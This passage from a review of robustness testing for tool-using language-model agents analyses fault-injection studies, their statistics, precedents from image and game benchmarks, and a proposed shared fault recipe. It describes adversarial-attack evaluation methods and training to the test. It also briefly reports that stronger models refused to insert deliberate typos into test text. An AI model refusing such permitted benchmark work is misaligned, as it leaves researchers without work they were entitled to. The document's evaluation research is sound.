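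Repeating the same tasks reduces uncertainty less than adding new ones would. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their 26 airline tasks five times, for 130 runs per agent. If the runs were on 130 unrelated tasks, the standard error at a score of 70% would be four percentage points. If the agent always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest, the extra runs would add no information about how it handles tasks outside the set, and the standard error would stay at nine points. The actual standard error is between these two figures.

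Published margins of error can therefore be misleadingly small. Zhou and colleagues give a margin of about 1.6 points for each model's average score under perturbation. They treat the 3,522 perturbed tasks as independent, but all of them derive from the same 199 originals, so the true margin is probably larger. It would be about seven points in the extreme case where every version of a task had the same result. The top five models scored between 50.2% and 52.9%, too close to rank with any confidence.

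Wang and colleagues report margins of about two points on their airline scores and describe them as standard deviations across runs. The scores are consistent with 12 tasks run four times each. Each task would then be worth 8.3 points of a run's score, so if the runs differed at all, their standard deviation would be at least 3.6 points, more than the reported margins. Even a correct standard deviation across runs would leave out the uncertainty from using only 12 tasks, which is about 13 points for an agent with a 70% success rate.

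On the τ-bench dashboard, the first and third agents in the Princeton HAL ranking have overall robustness scores of 0.99 and 0.98. If the top agent failed one more of the 26 tasks in one of the three perturbed conditions, its score would fall by about 0.016, more than the gap between the two. The last-place agent's score of 0.85 is more likely to reflect a real difference in robustness. Chance also can't easily explain why the average loss from tool faults is 3% in one study and 44% in another, since both averages cover at least a dozen agents.

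### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could find the causes of the disagreement by testing every perturbation recipe with the same models, harnesses and base tasks. They could start with the 26 Princeton airline tasks and the Princeton models, switching off automatic retries and making the first tool call fail every time, as Zhou and colleagues do. If retention falls from 0.97 to about 0.56, differences in how often agents encounter errors explain most of the disagreement. If it stays near 1, the explanation must lie in the models or the tasks, and running the small open models on the same 26 tasks would help to tell which.

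The full experiment would need seven conditions: the clean tasks, plus the text changes and the tool faults from each of the three studies. It would also need large and small models, at least one harness that retries failed calls and one that doesn't, and tasks from several benchmarks.

The number of tasks needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. If a fault changes the result on about a quarter of tasks, the standard error of the difference between two agents' drops in score would be about 14 points with 25 tasks and about five points with 200. Two hundred tasks would therefore be enough to detect a ten-point difference, but no single τ-bench domain has that many, so the researchers would have to pool tasks from several domains.

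Testing six models in two harnesses on 200 tasks, three times under each of the seven conditions, takes 50,400 runs. Zhang and colleagues list a cost of $216 for their nine combinations of model and harness, or at most 24 cents per run. At that price the crossed experiment would cost about $12,000, though customer-service tasks with a simulated user, or more expensive models, could change the figure considerably.

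Researchers would have to log each fault when they inject it and again if it reaches the model. They should also store the noisy text and reuse it. This is easy for reworded requests but harder for Wang and colleagues' tool noise, which depends on what each agent looks up. Researchers could save a corrupted reply for each combination of tool and arguments, so that two agents making the same call receive the same noise.

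The results would then suggest why the scores disagree. If the recipes agree once the researchers compare only runs with the same number of visible errors, the scores differed mostly because the groups applied different amounts of perturbation. If small models lose far more than large ones under every recipe, the choice of models matters most. If shop tasks suffer more than airline tasks in every model and harness, the choice of base tasks matters most.

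The rankings could also change from one recipe to the next, even with enough tasks to rule out chance. For instance, an agent that is good at retrying might be bad at noticing false data. In that case, no single robustness score would describe an agent, and each result would apply only to the kind of fault tested.

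## What shared perturbation protocols did for image recognition and reinforcement learning

Results for image classifiers and game-playing programs were once hard to compare because each research group blurred images or randomized games in its own way. Between 2017 and 2020, several teams published shared protocols to fix this.

### ImageNet-C (2019)

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test whether a classifier can name the object in a picture. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) damaged its validation images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the damaged images as ImageNet-C so that every group could test on identical files. They hoped this would stop researchers from changing the criteria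 for success or reporting only favourable results.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each type of corruption:

corruption error = (the classifier's error rates, summed over the five levels) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed over the same levels)

For example, AlexNet misclassified an average of 60.7% of images across the five levels of JPEG compression, and the newer ResNet-50 misclassified about 46.7%. ResNet-50's corruption error for JPEG is therefore 46.7 / 60.7, or 77%. A model's overall score is the average of its corruption errors over all 15 corruptions.

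A second score, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error rate by 17.2 points and ResNet-50's by 22.8, so ResNet-50's relative error is over 130%, even though it made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on compressed images.

Across all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 averaged 76.7% on the first score and 105% on the second. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that classifiers had become more accurate since AlexNet but that their robustness had barely changed. This conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the drop in accuracy. Calculating retention from the published scores gives a different answer.

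| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Average accuracy on corrupted images | 21% | 39% |
| Drop | 35 points | 37 points |
| Retention | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Testing on many kinds of corruption helped expose remedies that work for only one kind. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran images through a noise-removal program before classifying them, ResNet-50's average corruption error rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the program removed fine detail from images that had no noise.

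Dividing by AlexNet's error rate also gives more weight in the score to the corruptions AlexNet handled well, so an extra point of error on brightness counts 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise (random bright and dark specks).

The choice of corruptions drew criticism almost immediately. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) pointed out that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotated, shifted or partly covered objects. The paper introduced another benchmark to cover more of the problems that arise in real applications.

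### Training on something similar to the test

Developers often make classifiers more robust by randomly altering the training images, a technique called data augmentation. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the 15 test corruptions and asked anyone who did so to disclose it. They allowed other alterations and supplied four extra corruptions for tuning models.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) demonstrated a loophole in this rule in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. None of their training images had motion blur, but some combined several shifted copies of the same picture, which can look like blur. Networks trained on these combined images did much better on motion-blurred photographs, while networks trained with colour changes did not.

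To measure such similarities, they recorded the average change each alteration caused in a network's internal representation of an image. They then calculated the distance between each test corruption and the most similar alteration in a training method. Across 512 combinations of alterations, smaller distances generally went with lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

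If a training method helps mainly because it resembles the test, its advantage should shrink on different corruptions. To test this, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severity so that a network with ordinary training had about the same error rate on both sets.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, old → new |
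|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 → 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 → 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 → 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 → 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian adds square patches of noise to the training images. On ImageNet-C, it matched AugMix, which combines many kinds of alteration, and easily beat AutoAugment. On the new corruptions, it lost seven-eighths of its gain and finished behind both. Every augmentation method tested did worse on the new corruptions, but the broader ones kept much of their gain.

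The new corruptions weren't simply harder. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation. Three did better on the new set than on the old one, one did about the same, and one did about a point worse.

The new set's weakness is that ten corruptions are still very few. If two had been left out, the error rates for AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues recommend reserving some dissimilar corruptions for a final test, much as researchers reserve images that a network has never seen. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the original 15 for this purpose.

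ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage. Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory instead and warn that doing so can change the results. Their ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 58.1% error on the original corruptions, compared with about 61% for the one Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, although differences in training could also explain the gap.

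*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant way to improve scores on corruption benchmarks, so Mintun and colleagues' warning still applies.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench (2020)

Other researchers test image classifiers with adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered very slightly to make a classifier fail. These are deliberate attacks rather than ordinary faults, but they show unusually well how a standard test can correct inflated claims and what it can still miss.

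To evaluate a defence, researchers attack the defended classifier and count the images it still classifies correctly. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look strong. Many attacks use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant doesn't change its answers, but the computer may then round the gradient to zero. The attack fails because it has no direction to follow, even though the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

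In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a suite, AutoAttack, that needs no adjustment for each defence. A classifier fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using several different attacks matters because one defence classified 89% of images correctly under the first attack and none under the second.

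Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and, for 48 of them, found lower accuracy than the original papers claimed. The difference was more than ten points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One classifier of handwritten digits fell from a claimed 64% to zero. The exception was a model whose original evaluation had used an attack that needed far more computation, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure. They also tested six classifiers with random components, three of them at two different limits on how far an attack could change an image. In all nine cases, accuracy was lower than the original papers claimed.

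Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, turned this test into a public leaderboard. They limit how far an attack may change an image, such as by at most 8 steps out of 255 for each colour value in the main CIFAR-10 ranking. They run the evaluation themselves and require developers to share the trained model, although they temporarily accept unverified entries. They exclude three kinds of classifier that can defeat standard attacks without being more robust, including those that give random answers.

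A standard attack can still overestimate robustness because it isn't designed for the specific defence being tested. For one model, the original paper claimed 52.4% accuracy, but it was 18.5% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues noticed that AutoAttack's one gradient-free attack had worked much better than its other three, which suggested that the gradients were misleading. They repeated that attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. This is a simple example of an adaptive attack, one tailored to the defence.

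AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever its gradient-free attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond its other attacks. The leaderboard also has a column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. Adaptive attacks can also miss weaknesses. Croce and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues, who broke many defences whose developers had already tried to design adaptive attacks against them.

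Researchers still use RobustBench. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) tests automatically assembled suites of attacks on RobustBench's collection of models. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind, but criticizes it for including only robust models, because readers can't see how much clean accuracy a defence loses without ordinary classifiers for comparison. VanillaBench adds these classifiers and finds that the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories.

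### Sticky actions (2017)

The Arcade Learning Environment lets researchers train agents on dozens of Atari games. Its early versions had no randomness, so the same joystick moves always produced the same result. An agent could get a high score by memorizing a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

Researchers tried several ways to prevent this, which made their results hard to compare. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) proposed a standard method called sticky actions. At every step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A new move therefore has a one-in-16 chance of being delayed by at least two steps if the agent keeps choosing it.

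They compared DQN, a well-known agent that learns from the screen, with the Brute, an agent designed to memorize successful sequences.

| Game | The Brute: normal → sticky | DQN: normal → sticky |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 673 → 687 |

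The Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders, but DQN scored higher once sticky actions were added. The original scores didn't show that the Brute relied on memorization while DQN learned from the screen, an important difference between the two agents. A third agent, which also learns from the screen, lost about a fifth of its score on those games with sticky actions, so they may make some games a little harder even for agents that don't memorize.

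Machado and colleagues considered several alternatives to sticky actions. Starting each game at a random point leaves it predictable from then on, so agents like the Brute still do well. Replacing some moves with random ones can be too harsh in a game such as Q*bert, where the player loses a life for one wrong jump. Real communication delays would prevent memorization, but they vary between computers, so other groups couldn't reproduce them. Sticky actions avoid these problems with a single parameter, and the researchers added them to the Arcade Learning Environment.

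### bsuite and the real-world suite (2019–2020)

Results from the same perturbation may not be comparable if groups train their agents for different lengths of time or calculate scores differently. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) therefore fixed the environments, the amount of training and the analysis. Its collection of experiments, bsuite, scores each one between 0 and 1.

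One group of tests adds random noise to the rewards in five simple tasks, such as balancing a pole or catching a falling block. Each task has 20 random seeds spread across five noise levels. Another group changes the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but it can disrupt a learning algorithm whose settings suit smaller numbers. Atari agents have the same difficulty because some games award far more points than others. Machado and colleagues describe agents that deal with this by recording only whether each reward is positive, negative or zero.

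Adjustable difficulty can also help identify why an agent fails. In bsuite's memory test, the agent sees a clue and has to act on it a set number of steps later. One agent did well up to 30 steps but performed close to chance beyond that. Its training had linked actions to earlier observations over sequences of only 30 steps, which explains the drop. An average score across all lengths would have hidden it.

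Osband and colleagues planned to have a committee review the tests every year. They also provided software that turns results into a standard appendix for a research paper. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) includes such an appendix, which compares three agents and names the 2019 release of the tests, so readers know which version produced the results.

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists nine problems that learning agents face outside simulators, including delayed signals, incomplete observations and safety limits. It provides adjustable versions of all but one, the need for agents to explain their decisions. The researchers tested two strong learning algorithms on simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, first with each problem alone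 and then with several together. In the combined tests, both algorithms failed quickly even when each disturbance was mild.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues generally trained the algorithms under the same disturbances they used to measure performance. A poor score therefore shows that an algorithm couldn't learn to walk in those conditions, but not how a robot that had already learned would respond to a new fault. Most stress tests of language-model agents measure how an already trained agent responds to new faults. The suite also doesn't seem to have settled which disturbances researchers should use, since another team released Robust Gymnasium, with its own set, five years later.

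### What carries over to language-model agents

Blurring a photograph of a frog doesn't change what it shows, so ImageNet-C could reuse the original labels. RobustBench likewise limits the size of each change so that the correct label should stay the same. The closest equivalent for a language-model agent is a reworded request, but even a careful paraphrase can lose an important detail.

Changing a tool result can change what the agent should do. If a flight search falsely reports that every flight on 27 May is full, and the agent can't discover the error, it should suggest another date. ImageNet-C reuses the labels of the clean images, but a tester who changes tool results can't simply reuse the answer from the clean task.

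For agents that use tools, sticky actions with a single repeat probability would also be mild in some tasks and severe in others. In most Atari games, repeating a joystick move for one more step does little harm. If the software running an airline agent sometimes repeated the agent's last tool call, a second reservation lookup would be harmless, but a second payment could charge the customer twice.

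An image benchmark can distribute images that are already perturbed because a classifier's answer to one image doesn't affect which image it sees next. Reworded requests could be distributed the same way, but a tool's output depends on how the agent calls it. A shared tool fault therefore has to be a rule applied while the agent runs, and sticky actions are a better model for this than ImageNet-C.

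ImageNet-C also benefits from a fixed reference model, AlexNet, which anyone can still run. A company can update or withdraw a commercial language model, so agent researchers who want a similar reference score would need a model with published weights and a fixed harness. They also couldn't copy RobustBench's exclusion of classifiers whose answers vary randomly, because most language-model agents vary from run to run. They would have to repeat each test.

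Independent testing is easier to carry over to agent benchmarks. AutoAttack exposed inflated claims because Croce and Hein ran the same suite on other researchers' models, whose developers had mostly chosen their own attacks. Agent benchmarks could also adapt AutoAttack's automatic warning to flag runs in which few of the injected faults reach the model. With such a warning, readers of the Princeton study would have known whether the near-perfect scores with broken tools came from the models' skill or the software's automatic retries.

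## What a shared recipe for agents would fix, and the objections

A shared recipe for agents would need to specify more details than ImageNet-C did, because the tools, the harness and the simulated customer can change how hard a fault is to handle. This table gives a complete recipe for a simple fault, in which the first tool call times out and a retry succeeds. The clean runs use the same settings without the timeout.

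| Field | Example recipe | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The first tool call in each of the 26 audited τ-bench airline tasks | One group breaks a lookup and another breaks a payment |
| Exact edit | The tool doesn't run, and the agent reads "Tool execution timed out" | Nobody knows how clear the error was or whether the action took effect |
| Severity | One fault in every task | "10% failures" can describe several different tests |
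| Timing | The first call | One group's faults come mid-task, where they may do more damage |
| Persistence | One call | A brief glitch and a permanent outage get the same name |
| Recovery rule | Any later call works normally, including a repeat of the first | Nobody knows whether the agent should retry, switch tools or stop |
| Random seed | None for the fault, which isn't random; seeds 1–5 for the models, where providers allow it | Random faults hit different calls in each group's test |
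| Solvability check | A script replays the reference solution with the timeout and one retry, and confirms the final database | Agents lose points on impossible tasks |
| Harness | A named code version, with automatic retries off and room for one extra step | The software retries before the model sees the error |
| User simulator | A named model version, prompt and temperature | A more helpful simulated customer raises scores |
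| Scorer | τ-bench's own checks of the database and messages | One group rewards any retry and another only a completed task |
| Number of runs | Five clean and five with the fault, per task | Bad luck looks like fragility |

The error text and timing come from Zhou and colleagues, who stop the task after the agent's next call and check whether that call is correct. In this version, the agent still has to finish the task. A recipe for a silent fault would need one more field to record what the agent had read before it relied on the false information.

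### Two meanings of "10% tool failures"

"10% tool failures" could mean that each call, including each retry, has an independent 10% chance of failing. It could also mean that one essential tool is down for the whole task in 10% of tasks. Suppose three agents attempt 100 tasks that each need ten successful calls. All three complete every task when no tool fails, and every tool has a substitute.

| Agent | Tasks solved if each call has a 10% chance of failing | Tasks solved if a tool is down in 10% of tasks |
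|---|---|---|
| Never retries | 35 | 90 |
| Retries up to twice | 99 | 90 |
| Retries up to twice, then tries another tool | Almost 100 | 100 |

Retrying is worth 64 tasks in one test and nothing in the other.

Even when benchmarks state a fault rate per call, their results may not be comparable. In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues kept the rate at 40% but varied the limits on how many random faults a task could contain and how many could hit the same tool in a row. When they raised the first limit from three to seven and the second from one to three, the success rate of their best system fell from 52.2% to 41.8%, while the untrained model stayed between 21% and 24%. Two groups that both reported a 40% fault rate could therefore get results ten points apart for the same agent.

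### What already exists

Several groups have published parts of a recipe. Wang and colleagues have released the code for AgentNoiseBench, and they use the same fixed prompt to write the noise for every agent. Zhou and colleagues have released their code, data and trained models, and they run a public leaderboard where anyone can upload an agent's answers for automatic marking. But the submitter runs the agent, so the answers alone don't prove that the agent faced the faults as specified. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard is also public.

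Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, complain that researchers still lack a general framework and reusable code for testing consistency across agents, tasks and perturbations. They define a perturbation broadly and give it an optional strength, such as the number of times in a row a model paraphrases a request. Their statistical test checks whether the perturbation changes the agent's sequence of tool calls. The test suits paraphrases, but it would penalize an agent for correctly retrying after a timeout.

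Groups often borrow one another's tasks, but fully independent reuse of perturbations is hard to find. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) test their training method on AgentNoiseBench, but eight of the paper's 12 authors also worked on that benchmark. Bench2Robust includes shop and airline tasks in which the customer is ambiguous or changes their mind, but these come from an earlier paper that five of Bench2Robust's ten authors helped write.

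Standards groups have begun to take an interest in agent reliability. MLCommons (2025), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, co-hosted a summit on the subject that 34 organizations attended. The other hosts included France's national metrology laboratory and the AI Verify Foundation. MLCommons had asked its members what tests they would want before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund.

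Later that year, *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) presented a prototype for MLCommons. For each task, such as airline booking, an agent has to show that it can do the job and stay within its limits before anyone tests its robustness. The ladder defines a robust agent as one that copes with noise, exceptions and unusual circumstances. That definition sets a goal but doesn't specify error messages, fault rates or retry rules.

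The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary practices for benchmarking language models. They focus on capability, but according to the draft, many also apply to robustness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to add repeated runs, reworded requests, altered data formats and fault injection. NIST's separate *AI Agent Standards Initiative* promotes industry-led standards and open protocols to help agents work securely and with one another.

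The Princeton comment also shows why standards bodies need comparable tests. Its writers tell NIST that agents often handle timeouts and malformed responses gracefully but remain vulnerable to changes in wording. Two other studies suggest the opposite, and the Princeton software's automatic retries may explain the difference. If NIST relied on the Princeton claim, it might give too little attention to tool faults. The writers also support publishing transcripts, which would show whether the injected errors had reached the models.

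### Training on the test

Developers will probably train agents on any recipe that becomes a standard. This happened with ImageNet-C, where one training method's gain shrank by seven-eighths when it was tested on unfamiliar corruptions. Training on a recipe is useful if it teaches a general habit, such as retrying after a temporary error, but the score is misleading if the agent has learned only the details of the test.

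Three projects offer some evidence on which of these happens. ToolRL-DR, by Zhou and colleagues, trains a model with 3 billion parameters on altered requests and tool lists. NoisyAgent, the method in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trains models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on noise from users and tools. Bench2Robust uses both training and written advice. The gains below have different baselines, so their sizes aren't comparable.

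| Method | Tasks in the test | Faults in the test | Gain under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL-DR | New | Tool errors, absent from training | Drop smaller by 8.4 points |
| ToolRL-DR variant, trained without misleading labels | New | Misleading tool labels | 4.2 points |
| ToolRL-DR variant, trained with misleading labels | New | Misleading tool labels | 11.5 points |
| NoisyAgent, 8B and 32B | New | Mostly the same kinds as in training | 3.8 and 4.7 points |
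| Bench2Robust, advice only | New | The same nine types the advice covers | 16.8 points |
| Bench2Robust, training only | New | The same nine types as in training | 6.3 points |
| Bench2Robust, training only | A new domain (airline) | The same nine types as in training | 2.7 points |

For **ToolRL-DR**, Zhou and colleagues took an existing training set and replaced its clean examples with ones that had typos, paraphrases, extra tools or misleading labels. None of these changes involved tool errors, but the trained model still handled tool errors better. Its score dropped by 23.1 points, about 27% less than the 31.5-point drop for the same base model trained on clean examples. It also gave up less often. In 1,194 tests with tool errors, the number with no second tool call fell from 380 to about 240.

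This is some evidence of general robustness, but it is weaker than it looks. The base model's drop was only 23.7 points. Training on clean examples apparently made the model worse at handling errors, and training on altered examples avoided most of that harm. With tool errors, the base model solved about 37% of tasks, the clean-trained model 32% and the ToolRL-DR model 41%. The four-point gain over the base model could be due to chance. The scoring rule also rewards an immediate retry after a message about expired credentials, so some of the extra persistence may help only in the test.

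The experiments with misleading labels separate general skill from familiarity more directly. The model trained only on clean data solved 18.8% of these tasks. Training on altered text and extra tools raised this to 23.0%, and a training set of the same size that also included misleading labels raised it to 30.3%. So a little over a third of the gain came without practice on the tested fault. Some of the rest may come from learning the benchmark's questionable answer key for abbreviated tool names.

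**NoisyAgent** adds noise to at most half of the practice runs for each task. It makes the noise harsher when the agent's success rate with noise comes within five points of its clean rate. Across the six domains of AgentNoiseBench, the 8B model averaged 3.8 points higher than one trained the same way without noise, and the 32B model averaged 4.7 points higher. Both also did better on clean tasks, by 1.3 and 1.8 points, so part of the gain reflects better general ability.

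The remaining gain could come from general robustness or from familiarity with the test's noise, since training covered roughly every kind of tool noise in the test and three of the five kinds of user noise. Separate scores for the other two, topic drift and users who probe the agent's limits, would help settle the question. On noisy shop tasks, the trained 8B model made 11.4 tool calls per task, down from 13.9 before training. Chen, Cai and colleagues see this as greater efficiency, but fewer calls can also mean fewer encounters with tool noise and fewer checks of the results.

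Training on noise doesn't always raise the score. When the researchers added noise to every practice run, the 8B model solved 13.25% of noisy delivery tasks, compared with 16% after training without noise.

Bench2Robust measured the 16.8-point gain from written advice on 402 shop tasks that the researchers had kept out of training. The advice includes estimated recovery rates, which wouldn't exist for an unfamiliar error, so part of the gain depends on knowing the faults in advance.

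The software also updated these estimates after each test task, using the benchmark's result for whether the agent had succeeded. An airline's agent would rarely get such reliable feedback, but most of the benefit doesn't depend on it. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, which includes the training tasks, the model solved 23.2% without advice, 37.8% with fixed estimates and 41.6% with updated ones. Much of the improvement came from a list of alternative tools and some general rules for recovery.

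Reinforcement learning raised success by 6.3 points even without the advice at test time. But the trained model gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on BFCL, with no clear gain on telecom tasks. Most of what it learned seems specific to the shop, and the tests can't show how it would handle a tenth type of fault. The benefit did extend to a lower fault rate. With the advice, the trained model still scored nine points higher than the untrained model when 5% of calls failed, compared with 40% in the main test.

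If a shop's tools often fail in these nine ways, training an agent on those faults will probably still help it serve the shop's customers. But its score on them would be a poor guide to how it handles anything else.

### Different environments and unrealistic faults

A common test may not predict how well an agent will do on a company's own tasks. AgentPerturb's robustness rankings barely agreed between two benchmarks, and Bench2Robust, which used the same fault-injection software throughout, gives similar evidence. On τ²-bench's shop tasks, Qwen3-235B kept 73% of its clean score, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B kept 28%. On BFCL, the two models kept almost the same share, 44% and 43%.

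This is a good reason not to rely on a single robustness score, but it doesn't count against shared recipes. Because the fault settings were the same, the difference probably comes from the tasks, including how many tool calls they require. If each benchmark had used its own faults, those could have explained the difference instead.

A standard could also keep unrealistic faults in use for years. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed local tools can't reproduce everything a live service does. Bench2Robust likewise notes that its faults were simulated rather than drawn from real incidents. If every group adopts the same unrealistic fault, their results may agree without predicting how agents behave in deployment.

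Publishing the exact recipe at least makes such problems easier to find. Zhou and colleagues describe their scoring rule in full, so readers can see that it rewards retrying with expired credentials. That mistake would be hard to spot if they had given only a general description of "authentication failures". A standard could require evidence that each fault occurs in real services, and its maintainers could remove faults that no longer occur.

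### Retired models and the cost of full grids

Wang and colleagues use a fixed prompt to generate noise, but another model may produce different noise from the same prompt. When Zhou and colleagues generated typos, stronger models tended to correct the text silently or refuse to add mistakes, so the researchers used the weaker GPT-4o mini. If OpenAI withdraws it and another group uses a stronger model, the typos may be milder and agents may seem to have become more robust.

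Storing the altered text solves this problem for requests and tool descriptions. Fixed rules can replace a language model for many other faults. Of Zhou and colleagues' 22 perturbations, the six tool errors and the five that duplicate a tool's name need no model. When a test needs a model to respond during the run, one with published weights is safer, because other groups can keep a copy. Bench2Robust uses such a model, Qwen3-235B, to play the customer.

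Zheng and colleagues found that results for single faults don't reliably predict results for pairs, but testing every combination of faults would be too expensive. A benchmark with 22 perturbations at three levels of severity has 231 pairs, or 2,079 combinations when each severity level is counted separately. Running each combination three times on 200 tasks would take about 1.25 million runs per agent, or roughly $300,000 at the 24 cents per run implied by Zhang and colleagues' programming experiment.

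Wang and colleagues limited their costs by sampling a quarter of the tasks, but this made their scores less precise. Testing fewer faults on more tasks would often be a better use of the same budget. Testers could start with single faults and add only the pairs likely to occur together, such as timeouts and out-of-date data during an outage.

### Keeping a public test useful

McGregor and colleagues propose disclosing only some information about a benchmark and refreshing its data periodically to stop developers from overfitting to it. The organizers of a stress test could hide the random seeds, some of the faults, or both.

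Hidden seeds stop developers from learning which calls will fail or which paraphrase will appear, but developers can still train on the same types of fault. They would make no difference to the timeout recipe, which always breaks the first call. A better check would change the error message to "The request took too long", move the timeout to the fourth call or require two retries. An agent that has learned to handle temporary errors should cope with all of these changes.

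Hiding whole types of fault gives stronger protection if they differ enough from the public ones. But outsiders can't check hidden tasks for errors, such as an answer key that requires the wrong tool. An independent organization could run the hidden test and publish each set of faults when it replaces that set, so others can check the old results.

Regular new versions let organizers correct mistakes and add faults that have become common, but scores from different versions may not be comparable. To measure the difference, the organizers could run several agents with published weights on both versions. If all of them score about five points lower on the new one, a similar drop in another agent's score probably doesn't mean it has become less robust.

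A small common core would cost much less than a full grid. It could contain a paraphrase, a missing detail that the user can supply, a timeout that clears on retry and a false success message that the agent can check. Including the clean tasks, there would be five conditions. Running each condition three times on 200 tasks would take 3,000 runs and cost about $720 per agent at the same 24 cents per run.

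Companies and research groups could then add local tests for problems that the core misses. An airline might find in its logs that seat maps are often out of date, or that its booking system sometimes restarts halfway through a change. It could publish recipes for these faults, and if other airlines had the same problems, the organizers could add the recipes to the next version of the core.
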